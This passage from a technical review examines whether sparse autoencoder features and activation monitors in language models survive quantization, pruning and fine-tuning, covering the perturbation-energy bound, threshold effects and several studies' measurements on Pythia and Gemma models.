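It is less clear how common ignored directions are in real models. GPT-2's unembedding matrix turns 768 numbers into 50,257 scores, and *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that about a dozen of the 768 directions have almost no direct effect on any score. They can still affect the scores indirectly. GPT-2 rescales the vector before this step, so extra length along an ignored direction shrinks the vector's other components and makes the model less certain. Earlier layers may also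 use these directions. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) describes earlier work in which the vector of a text's first token lay almost entirely in directions that the unembedding nearly ignores, yet attention heads used that token as a place to put spare attention. Directions that every later layer ignores must be rarer than directions that the unembedding ignores.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering vectors can differ greatly and still have nearly the same effect on behaviour. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, they steered with vectors for five traits, such as politeness, and then added a random direction at right angles to each vector. Classifiers scored the resulting text for the trait, and the extra direction moved the scores by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. I think this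 is weak evidence about SAE features, because each classifier measured only one trait and could miss any other change in the text.

Outputs can also stay the same because two changes cancel. If one layer rotates its activations and the next layer's weights undo the rotation, every feature of a frozen SAE may be scrambled even though the outputs don't change. In an extreme example from *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun and colleagues changed the weights of a handwritten-digit classifier until its hidden activations for 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants, while the predicted class of every training image stayed the same. Rounding and pruning are unlikely to produce changes that cancel in this way. Fine-tuning could do so more easily because it can adjust many layers together.

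Behaviour can also be preserved when features aren't simply because the shift in activations is small. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) pushed activations increasingly far along the direction of an SAE's error. The KL divergence typically stayed almost flat at first, then rose steadily. A shift within the flat range barely changes the outputs, but it can still make a feature disappear.

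### How a threshold turns a small shift into a lost feature

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs, in which a small change in a feature's pre-activation (its score before the cut-off) can easily switch the feature off. With a threshold of 1, a feature whose pre-activation is 1.05 has an activation of 1.05. If rounding the weights lowers the pre-activation to 0.95, the activation drops to 0. With an ordinary ReLU, it would drop only to 0.95.

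The threshold is part of the SAE, not the language model. Later layers receive the activation vector, which has hardly changed, so there is no reason to expect the model's outputs to change sharply.

The effect on the scores depends on how many of a feature's tokens have pre-activations near its threshold. Suppose a feature with a threshold of 1 has pre-activations of 3, 2, 1.05 and 1.02 on four tokens and below 1 on six others. If a modification lowers all ten by 0.1, the activations on the first four tokens become 2.9, 1.9, 0 and 0. Recall at $k = 2$ is still 1 and the correlation is 0.92, but the feature fires on half as many tokens. The same shift could stop a feature from firing at all if its pre-activations never rise far above 1.

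### Perturbation energy

*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) derives a limit on how much pruning can worsen a frozen SAE's reconstructions. The derivation starts with a single weight matrix $W$, which turns an input $x_{in}$ into the activation $x = Wx_{in}$. Pruning changes the matrix by $\Delta W$, so the activation becomes $x' = x + \delta$, where $\delta = \Delta W x_{in}$.

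Let $f(x)$ be the SAE's reconstruction of $x$. The derivation assumes that $f$ is Lipschitz, which means that there is a fixed number $L$ such that

$$\|f(x') - f(x)\| \le L\,\|x' - x\|$$

for any two vectors. If $L$ is 2, moving the input by 0.1 moves the reconstruction by at most 0.2. The new error splits into three parts:

$$x' - f(x') = [x - f(x)] + \delta + [f(x) - f(x')].$$

The first part is the old error, the second is the shift, and the third is the SAE's response to the shift, which is at most $L\|\delta\|$ long. A sum of vectors is never longer than their lengths added together, so for every token

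$$\|x' - f(x')\| \le \|x - f(x)\| + (1+L)\,\|\delta\|.$$

To get a bound on the average, square both sides and average over tokens. Let $E_0$ be the original model's average squared error and $\varepsilon^2$ the average of $\|\delta\|^2$. Squaring creates a term with the product of the old error and the shift. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of that product is at most $\sqrt{E_0\,\varepsilon^2}$. This gives

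$$E\|x' - f(x')\|^2 \le E_0 + 2(1+L)\sqrt{E_0\,\varepsilon^2} + (1+L)^2\varepsilon^2.$$

The right-hand side equals $(\sqrt{E_0} + (1+L)\,\varepsilon)^2$. For example, if $E_0 = 4$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $L = 1$, the average squared error can rise from 4 to at most 16.

Gupte and colleagues call $\varepsilon^2$ the perturbation energy. It depends on the inputs as well as the weights:

$$\varepsilon^2 = E\|\Delta W x_{in}\|^2 = \mathrm{tr}(\Delta W\,\Sigma\,\Delta W^\top) = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\|\Delta W v_i\|^2.$$

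Here $\Sigma$ is the average of $x_{in}x_{in}^\top$, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The $v_i$ are the principal directions of the inputs, and $\lambda_i$ is the inputs' average squared size along $v_i$. A weight change of a given size therefore causes more output error when it acts on directions where the inputs are large. The paper calls this expression a covariance-weighted norm, although $\Sigma$ is strictly a covariance only if the inputs average to zero. The algebra isn't specific to pruning, so $\Delta W$ could also be the rounding errors from quantization.

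### Why pruning methods differ

Magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT each use a different approximation to this energy to choose which weights to delete. Suppose one output depends on three inputs, and a method must delete two of the three weights.

| Input | Weight | Typical size of input | Typical size of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| B | −3 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 2 |

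Inputs A and B rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.95, while C is unrelated to both. All three average zero.

Magnitude pruning in effect treats all inputs as equally large and uncorrelated. It removes A and C, which gives an energy of 16 + 4 = 20. Wanda's score in effect uses only the diagonal of $\Sigma$. It removes B and C, which gives an energy of 9 + 4 = 13. Removing A and B gives an energy of only 16 + 9 − 2 × 0.95 × 4 × 3 = 2.2, because their weights have opposite signs and their contributions nearly cancel. A method needs the off-diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ to find this option. SparseGPT uses them, though it minimizes the energy only approximately.

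SparseGPT can also lower $\varepsilon^2$ by adjusting the remaining weights. For example, deleting B and C while lowering A's weight from 2 to 0.575 gives an $\varepsilon^2$ of about 4.9 instead of 13. The proofs in Gupte and colleagues don't cover these adjustments because they treat every changed weight as deleted, but the formula for $\varepsilon^2$ holds for any $\Delta W$.

### Testing the theory against measurements

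Gupte and colleagues deleted half the weights of Gemma 2 2B with each method and measured the energy. The table shows the average energy for each method and how much the SAEs' mean squared reconstruction error rose relative to the unpruned model.

| Layers | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (0–8) | 57.4; error +53% | 31.9; error +9% | 26.7; error +14% |
| Middle (9–17) | 47.1; error +60% | 21.2; error +8% | 20.7; error +24% |
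| Late (18–25) | 53.7; error +106% | 26.5; error +3% | 25.0; error +23% |

The energies rank the methods as predicted in all three groups. Magnitude pruning has about twice the energy of the other methods and does by far the most damage. The finer predictions fail, since Wanda has more energy than SparseGPT everywhere but its reconstruction error rises less.

An upper bound describes the worst case, so the error can stay small even when the energy is large. If the SAE reproduced a shift exactly, so that $f(x') = f(x) + \delta$, the error would not change, however large the energy.

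The layers don't follow the energy either. The middle layers have the lowest energy under every method, but they degrade most when Gupte and colleagues average over all three methods and eight benchmark scores. On reconstruction error alone the pattern is mixed, since magnitude pruning harms the late layers most. Gupte and colleagues attribute the damage in the middle layers to changes passed on from earlier ones. The measured energy leaves these out. When earlier layers are also pruned, the input to $W$ has itself shifted by some $\eta$, and the activation becomes

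$$x' = x + \Delta W x_{in} + (W + \Delta W)\,\eta.$$

The perturbation energy covers only the middle term. The bound would still hold with the total shift in place of $\delta$, but the paper reports only the local part of that shift.

Other work supports part of this explanation. *Determining Layer-wise Sparsity for Large Language Models Through a Theoretical Perspective* (2025) argues that errors from early layers accumulate with depth. In *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026) injected random noise into LLaMA-2-7B at one layer at a time. Noise about as large as the shift from pruning (1% of the activations' size) grew through subsequent layers when they injected it in early layers, but shrank when they injected it in middle or late layers. Noise a hundred times smaller grew wherever they injected it.

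Accumulation alone would make the late layers worst, so something else must explain why the middle layers do worse on the averaged scores. The shrinking that Jing and colleagues found is one candidate. Gupte and colleagues suggest that late layers depend less on what earlier layers computed, but they acknowledge that their theory does not explain the pattern. When they deleted only 20% of the weights in early layers and up to 60% in later ones, keeping the average at 50%, perplexity fell from 212 to 148 under Wanda and from 141 to 98 under SparseGPT. This fits their explanation, but perplexity measures the model's behaviour, not the SAE. A more direct test would prune only the early layers and measure the SAEs in the middle layers.

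### What the bound leaves out

Reconstruction error compares $x'$ with the SAE's reconstruction of $x'$, not with $x$. If a modification randomly shuffled the activation vectors among tokens, the average reconstruction error would not change, but nearly every feature's activation correlation would fall to about zero.

The energy also sums shifts in all directions, whereas a feature's pre-activation changes only with the shift along its own encoder direction. A small shift along that direction can switch the feature off, even though a large shift at right angles to it does not change the pre-activation. So $\varepsilon^2$ alone is not enough to predict one feature's correlation. Yeung's forecasts for compressed activations, for instance, used each feature's distance from the cut-off.

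Another problem is the Lipschitz assumption, which Gupte and colleagues justify for activation functions such as ReLU. The Gemma Scope SAEs in their main experiments use JumpReLU instead. If a feature has a threshold of 1 and encoder and decoder directions of length 1, moving the activation vector by 0.0002 can lower the feature's pre-activation from 1.0001 to 0.9999. The reconstruction then moves by about 1, which is 5,000 times as far. A smaller step across the threshold gives a larger ratio, so no fixed $L$ can bound it. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) excludes JumpReLU from its theory for this reason.

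TopK SAEs have jumps too. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2019) shows that when one unit replaces another in the top k at the same score, the output moves by that score times the difference between their directions. In the toy SAE, if the (0, 1) feature overtakes the diagonal one at a score of 4, the reconstruction jumps from (2.4, 3.2) to (0, 4), a distance of 2.5.

For JumpReLU, the per-token bound is easy to repair. Let $z$ be a feature's pre-activation and $\theta$ its threshold, and let $H$ be 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. The activation is then $z\,H(z-\theta)$, which splits into a continuous part and a step:

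$$z\,H(z-\theta) = \max(z-\theta,\,0) + \theta\,H(z-\theta).$$

The first part is a shifted ReLU, which is Lipschitz. The second changes only when a feature crosses its threshold, and then by exactly $\theta$. If all decoder directions have length 1 and $L$ now refers to the continuous part,

$$\|x' - f(x')\| \le \|x - f(x)\| + (1+L)\,\|\delta\| + \sum_{i \in C}\theta_i,$$

where $C$ is the set of features that switched on or off at that token. Smaller shifts usually push fewer features across their thresholds, so the original theory may still be roughly right on average. But the extra term depends on how many pre-activations lie close to their thresholds, which the perturbation energy does not measure. Gupte and colleagues did not count the crossings, so their results can't show how much of the added error on Gemma came from features switching on or off.

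## Reading a compressed model with the original dictionary

Gupte and colleagues measured how well an SAE reconstructs a pruned model's activations, but not which features were preserved. For each of two models, Duan ran a frozen SAE before and after quantization and compared each feature's activations to see which features were preserved. The Pythia-70M SAE has 32,768 features at layer 4, near the end of the six-layer model. The Gemma 2 2B SAE, from Gemma Scope, has 16,384 features at layer 12, about halfway through the model.

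Duan used round-to-nearest quantization to reduce the attention and MLP weights to 8, 7, 6, 5 or 4 bits and stored the results as ordinary floating-point numbers. The embeddings and normalization weights stayed at full precision. The text came from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The 0.1% minimum firing rate left 5,688 Pythia features (17% of the dictionary) and 7,144 Gemma features (44%).

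A feature "survives" if its activation correlation is above 0.9 and is "damaged" if it is below 0.5. In between, it is blurred.

| Model and bits | Median correlation | Survived | Blurred | Damaged | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 8 | 0.992 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0% | +1.0% |
| Pythia, 7 | 0.980 | 86.3% | 13.7% | 0% | +2.3% |
| Pythia, 6 | 0.940 | 62.4% | 36.6% | 1.0% | +14.7% |
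| Pythia, 5 | 0.850 | 38.0% | 49.5% | 12.6% | +71.2% |
| Pythia, 4 | 0.636 | 14.5% | 47.8% | 37.7% | +371% |
| Gemma, 8 | 0.971 | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% | +2.6% |
| Gemma, 7 | 0.950 | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% | −5.6% |
| Gemma, 6 | 0.903 | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% | +4.0% |
| Gemma, 5 | 0.778 | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% | +17.7% |
| Gemma, 4 | 0.451 | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% | +46.1% |

At 6 bits, almost half of Gemma's active features have correlations below 0.9, but none falls below 0.5. A simple calculation explains most of this. If rounding adds random noise with $n$ times the variance of a feature's activations, the correlation is $1/\sqrt{1+n}$. It reaches 0.9 at $n = 0.23$ and 0.5 only at $n = 3$, which is 13 times as much noise. Removing one bit doubles the rounding step, which roughly quadruples the noise variance. A feature that has just dropped below 0.9 should therefore drop below 0.5 after losing about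 two more bits. Gemma's median feature did this, falling from 0.903 at 6 bits to 0.451 at 4. The calculation is only approximate, since the noise variance implied by Gemma's medians roughly doubled with each bit removed between 8 and 6 and grew sixfold between 5 and 4, instead of quadrupling each time.

It is less clear whether a blurred feature keeps its label. A feature's correlation can fall to 0.8 because it has lost its weak firings, in which case its strongest examples and its label stay the same. The correlation can also fall because the feature's strongest tokens have swapped ranks with weaker ones. Top-activation recall would help separate these cases, but the study reports only correlations.

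The result also depends heavily on the read-out layer. When Duan repeated the test at layer 2 of Pythia, 99.95% of features survived at 6 bits and 94.7% at 5 bits, compared with 62.4% and 38.0% at layer 4. The paper treats this as evidence that the pattern isn't specific to one layer, and correlations do fall with each lost bit at both layers, but by very different amounts. Rounding errors that build up from layer to layer would explain the gap, though each layer has its own SAE, which may be more or less sensitive. Perplexity is the same whichever layer is read, so at 6 bits someone auditing layer 2 would find nearly all features intact in a model that predicts text noticeably worse.

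### How much depends on the cut-off

For Pythia at 6 bits, Duan also tried cut-offs other than 0.9:

| Cut-off for survival | Features that survive |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 80.1% |
| 0.85 | 73.1% |
| 0.90 | 62.4% |
| 0.95 | 44.4% |

The share of damaged features changes too, from 0.04% with a cut-off of 0.3 to 9.5% with a cut-off of 0.7.

There is no such table for Gemma, but its median correlations suggest that the cut-off matters at least as much there. At 6 bits the median is 0.903, just above the cut-off of 0.9, so the finding that about half the features survive depends partly on where the cut-off was set. At 7 bits the median is 0.950, so a cut-off of 0.95 would raise the share of features lost from 18.7% to about 50%.

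The choice of cut-off can reverse a comparison between models. At 8 bits, slightly more features survive on Gemma than on Pythia. With a cut-off of 0.98, however, more than half of Pythia's features would survive and fewer than half of Gemma's, because the median is 0.992 for Pythia and 0.971 for Gemma.

The same-model comparison rules out the measuring pipeline as a source of this drift, but the study doesn't relate a correlation of 0.9 to any practical use of features. An alarm that only has to catch very strong activations might work well at 0.8, while one with a threshold close to the feature's typical activation might fail even at 0.95. The median correlations are more informative than the survival rates because they don't depend on a cut-off.

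### Lower perplexity with fewer surviving features

The paper's main claim is that perplexity can fail to reflect damage to features. Its best example is Gemma at 7 bits, where perplexity improved by 5.6% although 18.7% of active features did not survive. The improvement recurred in five random samples of the text, with perplexity falling by 6.3% to 6.7%. A faulty quantizer is an unlikely cause, because the errors in the 7-bit weights were of normal size, between those at 8 and 6 bits.

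At 6 bits, the direction of the change depends on how one computes perplexity. The main test cut the text into separate blocks of 256 tokens, so the model had almost no context at the start of each block. A second test used a 2,048-token sliding window, moved it forward 512 tokens at a time, and scored only the new tokens. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* notes that giving each prediction more context this way usually improves the score.

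| Gemma 2 2B | Perplexity in blocks | Perplexity with sliding window |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 458.5 | 46.4 |
| 8 bits | 470.6 | 46.8 |
| 7 bits | 432.6 | 43.4 |
| 6 bits | 476.8 | 44.8 |

When precision drops from full to 6 bits, perplexity rises by 4.0% in the first column and falls by 3.5% in the second. Duan concludes that perplexity is sensitive to the protocol but feature survival is not. However, the study measured Gemma's features only on 256-token blocks of text, so it is unknown whether their survival would change with longer contexts.

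A bigger problem is the first row, because Gemma 2 2B normally does much better than this. On a model card that covers Gemma 2 2B despite its title, fedric95, in *Llamacpp Quantizations of Meta-Llama-3.1-8B*, reports a full-precision perplexity of 8.92 on WikiText-2. Even the most heavily compressed copy there, in a format called Q2_K, scored 13.9. For comparison, Taylor and McCoy, in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, measured 10.8 for the smaller Gemma 3 1B. Duan's uncompressed Gemma therefore predicted text far worse than a normal copy compressed to about 2.6 bits per weight. It also did worse than Pythia-70M, a model about 30 times smaller, which scored 67.8 in blocks of 512 tokens. (Pythia splits text into different tokens, so that comparison is only rough.)

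Short blocks can't be the whole explanation, since the score was still five times the usual one when a sliding window gave the model plenty of context. The cause may be a missing beginning-of-sequence token, a marker that Gemma models expect at the start of their input. In *Gemma-2-9B-it scores*, a discussion opened by saishf, Hugging Face's leaderboard team said this was most likely why Gemma 2 models had scored so badly on its tests. In *Bad test results using lm-evaluation-harness*, smart-liu found the same cause for terrible results from the earlier Gemma 7B. Duan joined the lines of WikiText-2 into one stream and cut it into blocks, so most blocks would lack the marker unless the program added it to each one. This is a guess, but it would be easy to check.

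A poor baseline weakens the finding in two ways. First, perplexity can drop simply because noise makes a model that is often confidently wrong less confident. Suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability of 1% at half of all positions and 90% at the other half. Its perplexity is 10.5. If noise moves these probabilities to 2% and 85%, perplexity falls to 7.7, although the model has not learned anything. Duan suggests that rounding may act as mild regularization but doesn't test this. On the normally working model, fedric95 found that compression raised perplexity from 8.92 to 8.93 at 8 bits, 8.96 at 6 bits and 9.23 in the common 4-bit format Q4_K_M. Those formats differ from plain rounding and don't include a 7-bit one, so this isn't an exact replication. Still, the improvement at 7 bits probably depends on the unusual baseline.

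The other concerns the features, whose activations came from the same pipeline as the perplexity of 458. The SAE was therefore applied to a model that wasn't working normally, and it's hard to say whether survival would be higher or lower in a Gemma that was. This problem is less obvious in the Pythia results, but they don't show the surprising pattern either. As bits decrease, perplexity gets worse at every step and survival falls.

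### Perplexity stayed close, but the outputs moved

Even with a normal baseline, stable perplexity would not show that the model's behaviour was preserved. Duan also compared Gemma's logits, the scores that the model turns into next-token probabilities. The average logit changed by 0.31 at 8 bits, 0.58 at 7 bits and 1.00 at 6 bits. The cosine between the original and modified logits was 0.998, 0.992 and 0.978 at the same three precisions. Both measures rank the three copies in the same order as feature survival does, but the 7-bit copy has the best perplexity.

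The outputs did change at 7 bits, so the result partly shows that perplexity is a coarse measure of behaviour. How much the outputs changed in practice is unclear. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so an average logit change of 0.58 could matter a lot or very little. KL divergence or token agreement would measure this, but the paper doesn't report them. Without them, the Gemma result supports only the weaker claim of a mismatch between features and perplexity, not one between features and behaviour.

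Compressed models that people download give more direct evidence of how much perplexity can miss. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, tested 27 models in GGUF, a file format widely used to run models on home computers. They asked each model to define 429 rare English words and, separately, to write sentences containing them. In the Q2_K format, perplexity rose almost equally for two models, by 44.7% and 47.6%, but one lost 3.6% of its correct definitions and the other lost 43.6%.

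The models often kept using words that they could no longer define. At full precision, the one-billion-parameter Granite 4.0 model correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. Its Q2_K copy responded that "dirge" was not a recognized English word, but when asked to use it in sentences, it included the word in every one, for example as something one takes through Europe. Singh and colleagues did not look at SAE features, so their study leaves open whether a feature for funeral music had disappeared, but it does show that two models with similar perplexity can differ greatly in knowledge.

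The results at 4 bits are more reassuring. Every model with at least a billion parameters kept its rare words in the Q4_K_M format. In Duan's test, only 12.4% of Gemma's features survived at 4 bits. If Q4_K_M models lost a similar share, most features could degrade without harming these definitions. But plain 4-bit rounding raised Gemma's perplexity by 46%, compared with 3.4% for Q4_K_M in fedric95's test, so Q4_K_M may well lose far fewer features.

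### Which features survive

Duan also tried to predict which features would survive 6-bit rounding, using only their activations in the full-precision model. A logistic regression took four inputs for each feature, all on a logarithmic scale: how rarely it fires, its average activation, its peak activation, and the ratio of peak to average. Its AUC on held-out features was 0.92 for Pythia and 0.97 for Gemma. AUC is the chance that the regression ranks a random surviving feature above a random lost one, so guessing gives 0.5.

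Peak activation was the best single predictor of whether a feature survived. On Pythia, 13% of the quarter of features with the lowest peaks survived, compared with 96% of the quarter with the highest. On Gemma, the figures were 5% and 92%. This makes sense if rounding adds a similar amount of noise to every feature, because the same noise is larger relative to a weak signal. Features with low peaks may also have a larger share of their activations close to the SAE's threshold, where a small shift switches them off.

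Rarer features survived better, and rarity had the largest coefficient in the regression, but that doesn't make it the most important cause. The log of the peak-to-average ratio equals the log peak minus the log average, so changes in the coefficients on these three variables can cancel out and leave the predictions the same. Rarity is also tied to signal strength, because if two features have the same average activation over all tokens, the one that fires less often must fire more strongly when it does.

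When Duan grouped features only by how often they fire, without these adjustments, the more frequent ones were still more likely to be lost in both models. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* reports the same pattern for pruned models with retrained dictionaries. This is mildly encouraging for an auditor who cares about rare dangers, but the minimum firing rate still excludes the rarest features.

The high AUC may overstate how useful the regression is in practice. Fitting it requires knowing which features survived in a quantized copy of the model, and anyone who knows that can look at the correlations directly. A rule based on peak activation alone needs no fitting, so an auditor could use it to avoid relying on weak features before anyone chooses a quantizer.

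### The same features are fragile under light pruning

To see whether pruning harms the same features, Duan removed the smallest weights from each model until its perplexity was close to that of the 6-bit copy. This meant removing 17.5% of the affected weights in Pythia and about 16% in Gemma. Pythia lost 39.0% of features with pruning and 37.6% with rounding. Gemma lost 61.4% with pruning and 48.7% with rounding, though the pruned model's perplexity was also slightly higher.

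The study measures the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of features lost under both methods divided by the number lost under at least one. The index was 0.86 on Pythia and 0.79 on Gemma. If the two methods affected features independently, losses of this size would give 0.24 and 0.37. The Gemma figure is about as high as it can be, because the two sets differ in size. The index would be 0.79 if every feature lost to rounding were also lost to pruning, so nearly all of them evidently were. Duan also ranked all active features by their loss of correlation under each method, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98 in both models.

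This suggests that fragility depends mostly on the feature and the SAE, and that a list of fragile features from one compression method would be useful for another. But light magnitude pruning is similar to rounding, since both make many small changes across the whole model and set the smallest weights to zero. Wanda or SparseGPT at 50% sparsity would be a harder test.

Gupte and colleagues pruned half the weights of Gemma 2 2B with magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT, and one of their tests measured absorption. Absorption occurs when a feature that should fire on all words beginning with S, for example, fails to fire on a few of them and an unrelated feature carries the information instead. Averaged over all layers, the absorption score was 0.084 before pruning, 0.080 after magnitude pruning, 0.079 after Wanda and 0.083 after SparseGPT. Magnitude pruning did not raise the average even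 though it doubled the SAE's squared reconstruction error, but it did raise absorption in the middle layers, from 0.067 to 0.079. The test covers only first-letter features, so it gives little evidence about the rest of the dictionary.

### Flat reconstruction error on Gemma 3

A 2026 LessWrong post, *Understanding the effects of compression on model performance and interpretability*, tested Gemma 3 4B and 12B with two quantizers used in practice, LLM.int8 (8-bit) and NF4 (4-bit), both from the bitsandbytes library. The original SAEs worked about as well on the compressed models as on the uncompressed ones, which seems at first to contradict Duan.

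| Model and bits | Change in cross-entropy | Variance the SAE leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | – | 0.35% |
| 4B, 8 bits | +0.55% | 0.38% |
| 4B, 4 bits | +1.99% | 0.38% |
| 12B, original | – | 0.42% |
| 12B, 8 bits | −0.30% | 0.41% |
| 12B, 4 bits | +2.69% | 0.44% |

Cross-entropy is the logarithm of perplexity. The last column measures a form of reconstruction error and doesn't compare features between the original and compressed models. According to the post, that comparison is still needed. There is no contradiction, because an SAE can reconstruct a shifted vector well with a different set of features.

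The post also checked whether compression had moved the vectors far enough for the test to be meaningful. They moved by 1.10 to 1.87 times the SAE's own reconstruction error, which the post interprets as the SAE absorbing a real change. But an SAE can only absorb a change by changing its feature activations. If every activation had stayed the same, so would the reconstruction, and a shift in a direction unrelated to the original error would have at least doubled the squared error. Since the error barely changed, the activations probably changed, but the post's data can't show whether a few changed a lot or many changed slightly.

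The unexplained variance is also surprisingly small. For Gemma 2 2B, the SAEs that Gupte and colleagues used left about 12% of the variance unexplained before pruning. A few very large activations might account for the difference. If they make up most of the variance in Gemma 3, an SAE can leave very little unexplained by reconstructing them well, and errors on ordinary features would hardly affect the result. Reconstruction error is therefore weak support for the post's advice to reuse the original SAEs, though the advice may still be right.

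### Fixed alarms and other ways of reading a model

As the ten-token example showed, correlation misses shifts and changes of scale that can make an alarm useless. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) uses artificial data to show how large the effect can be. Shifting all of a detector's scores by the same amount left its AUC unchanged, but accuracy at the old threshold fell from 73.5% to 55%. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the loss. When the signal became weaker relative to the noise, a new threshold recovered only 17% to 37% of the loss.

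Varshney recommends telling these cases apart by fitting a line that predicts the quantized model's scores from the original ones. For SAE features this would take almost no extra computation, because the five running sums that give a feature's correlation also give the line's slope and intercept. Duan's program already computed those sums, so it could have been used to detect features that had shifted or shrunk.

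Varshney also tested a "refusal direction" in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Researchers estimate this direction from a sample of prompts, so two estimates differ even if the model is the same. At 8 bits, the cosine with the original direction was 0.9999. At 4 bits it was 0.965, while two estimates from separate halves of the prompts within the 4-bit model had an average cosine of 0.980 (standard deviation 0.005). The direction had therefore rotated slightly, by more than sampling variation would explain. A frozen SAE doesn't have this sampling problem because its features are fixed in advance.

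Probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations, may remain reliable after compression more often than single SAE features. According to Varshney's summary of a later study by Duan, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, quantization hardly changed how probes ranked examples, with a median AUC loss between 0.002 and 0.006 over 840 test conditions. A probe can combine evidence from every activation dimension, so noise partly averages out, whereas an SAE feature depends on one direction and a threshold. An operator monitoring a quantized model might therefore do better with a probe or a group of related features than with one SAE feature.

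### GPTQ, AWQ and other deployed quantizers

Feature-by-feature tests with GPTQ or AWQ still seem to be missing. Duan warns that the survival rates may not carry over to deployed quantizers, and Gupte and colleagues leave quantization to future work. GPTQ rounds weights in a way that keeps each layer's outputs close to the original, much as SparseGPT does for pruning, so it should cause less perturbation energy than plain rounding at the same number of bits, and more features should survive. Many deployed formats also use a separate step size for each small block of weights, which keeps one large weight from making the rounding coarser for a whole channel.

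Anyone repeating the study with these methods should first check that the compressed model works. *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization* (2026) reports that AWQ copies of Gemma 2 9B failed at every bit width and with every random seed. They scored a perfect 1.0 on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness and zero on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The cause is unknown, and comparing features on such a model would not show how quantization affects features in general.

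## Reading a fine-tuned model with the original dictionary

Unlike compression, fine-tuning is meant to change a model's behaviour, so a low preservation score may only mean that the training worked. If developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, its features should respond differently to those requests, but its features for French verbs or Python syntax should stay the same. A useful test has to distinguish between these two groups.

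Fine-tuning can damage a model's abilities outside the training task. *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* describes "concept forgetting", in which models fine-tuned on one task became much worse at recognizing concepts from other tasks.

The simplest way to separate the two groups is to compare features on different kinds of text. Many features should change on text from the training task, but most should stay the same on unrelated text. A complete check would use both kinds of text and also measure the model's outputs on each, but existing studies usually do only part of this.

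### Similar activations, different feature vectors

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B IT, a small chat model, updating all the weights. The tasks were MultiNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another), GSM8K (school mathematics), WildJailbreak (refusing harmful requests) and tool calling. Tool calling had 50 training examples, and the other tasks had 2,000 each.

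Chopra applied frozen SAEs from Gemma Scope 2 at layers 7, 13 and 22 of the model's 26 layers. At each token, Chopra measured the cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned models' raw activation vectors, and between their feature vectors. The table shows the averages at the end of training for dictionaries of 262,144 features.

| Training task | Raw cosine at layers 7, 13, 22 | Feature-vector cosine at layers 7, 13, 22 |
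|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996, 0.992, 0.960 | 0.874, 0.830, 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996, 0.993, 0.968 | 0.894, 0.909, 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998, 0.996, 0.980 | 0.898, 0.883, 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999, 0.995, 0.976 | 0.949, 0.957, 0.873 |

The largest gap is at layer 22 after MultiNLI training. The paper's introduction gives the feature-vector cosine there as 0.509 instead of 0.557. More than half of the drop occurred within the first 400 examples, after which the cosine was 0.740. Chopra concludes that the raw activations stay stable despite a large change in meaning.

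Chopra tested each copy only on held-out examples from its own task, where features ought to change, so the cosines can't show whether features for unrelated subjects survived. Chopra also reports no accuracy, refusal rate or perplexity, so a feature-vector cosine of 0.557 could come from a model that had become good at MultiNLI or from one that the training had broken.

### Whether the two cosines are comparable

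A few large entries can keep the raw cosine high however the rest of the vector changes. Suppose fine-tuning changes an activation vector from (100, 3, 4) to (100, 4, −3). The cosine between the two vectors is 0.998, but it is 0 when computed on only the last two entries. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) proves more generally that the cosine between two vectors approaches 1 as an entry they share grows.

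Language models often have such a dominant component. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction held 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. To see how much this could matter for Chopra's result, let $s$ be the share of the vectors' squared length that fine-tuning left unchanged, and $c$ the cosine between the remaining parts. If the vectors keep their length,

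$$\text{raw cosine} = s + (1-s)\,c.$$

With a raw cosine of 0.960 and $s = 0.9$, $c$ is 0.6, so the remaining parts differ about as much as the feature vectors do. If $s = 0.5$, $c$ is 0.92, and most of the gap is still unexplained. Chopra doesn't report $s$ for Gemma 3 1B. Removing the average activation and the dominant direction before computing the raw cosine would show how much of the gap these two components cause.

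The SAE's thresholds lower the other cosine because a small shift can turn a feature off. That cosine is also ambiguous, since very different changes can produce similar values. Suppose 100 features fire on a token, each with activation 1. If fine-tuning replaces 44 of them with other features of the same strength, the cosine falls to 0.56. If a single feature rises from 1 to 19 and the other 99 stay the same, it falls to 0.55. Nearly half the labels no longer apply to that token in the first case, but all of them still apply in the second. Activation correlations for individual features would help distinguish the two cases, but Chopra doesn't report any.

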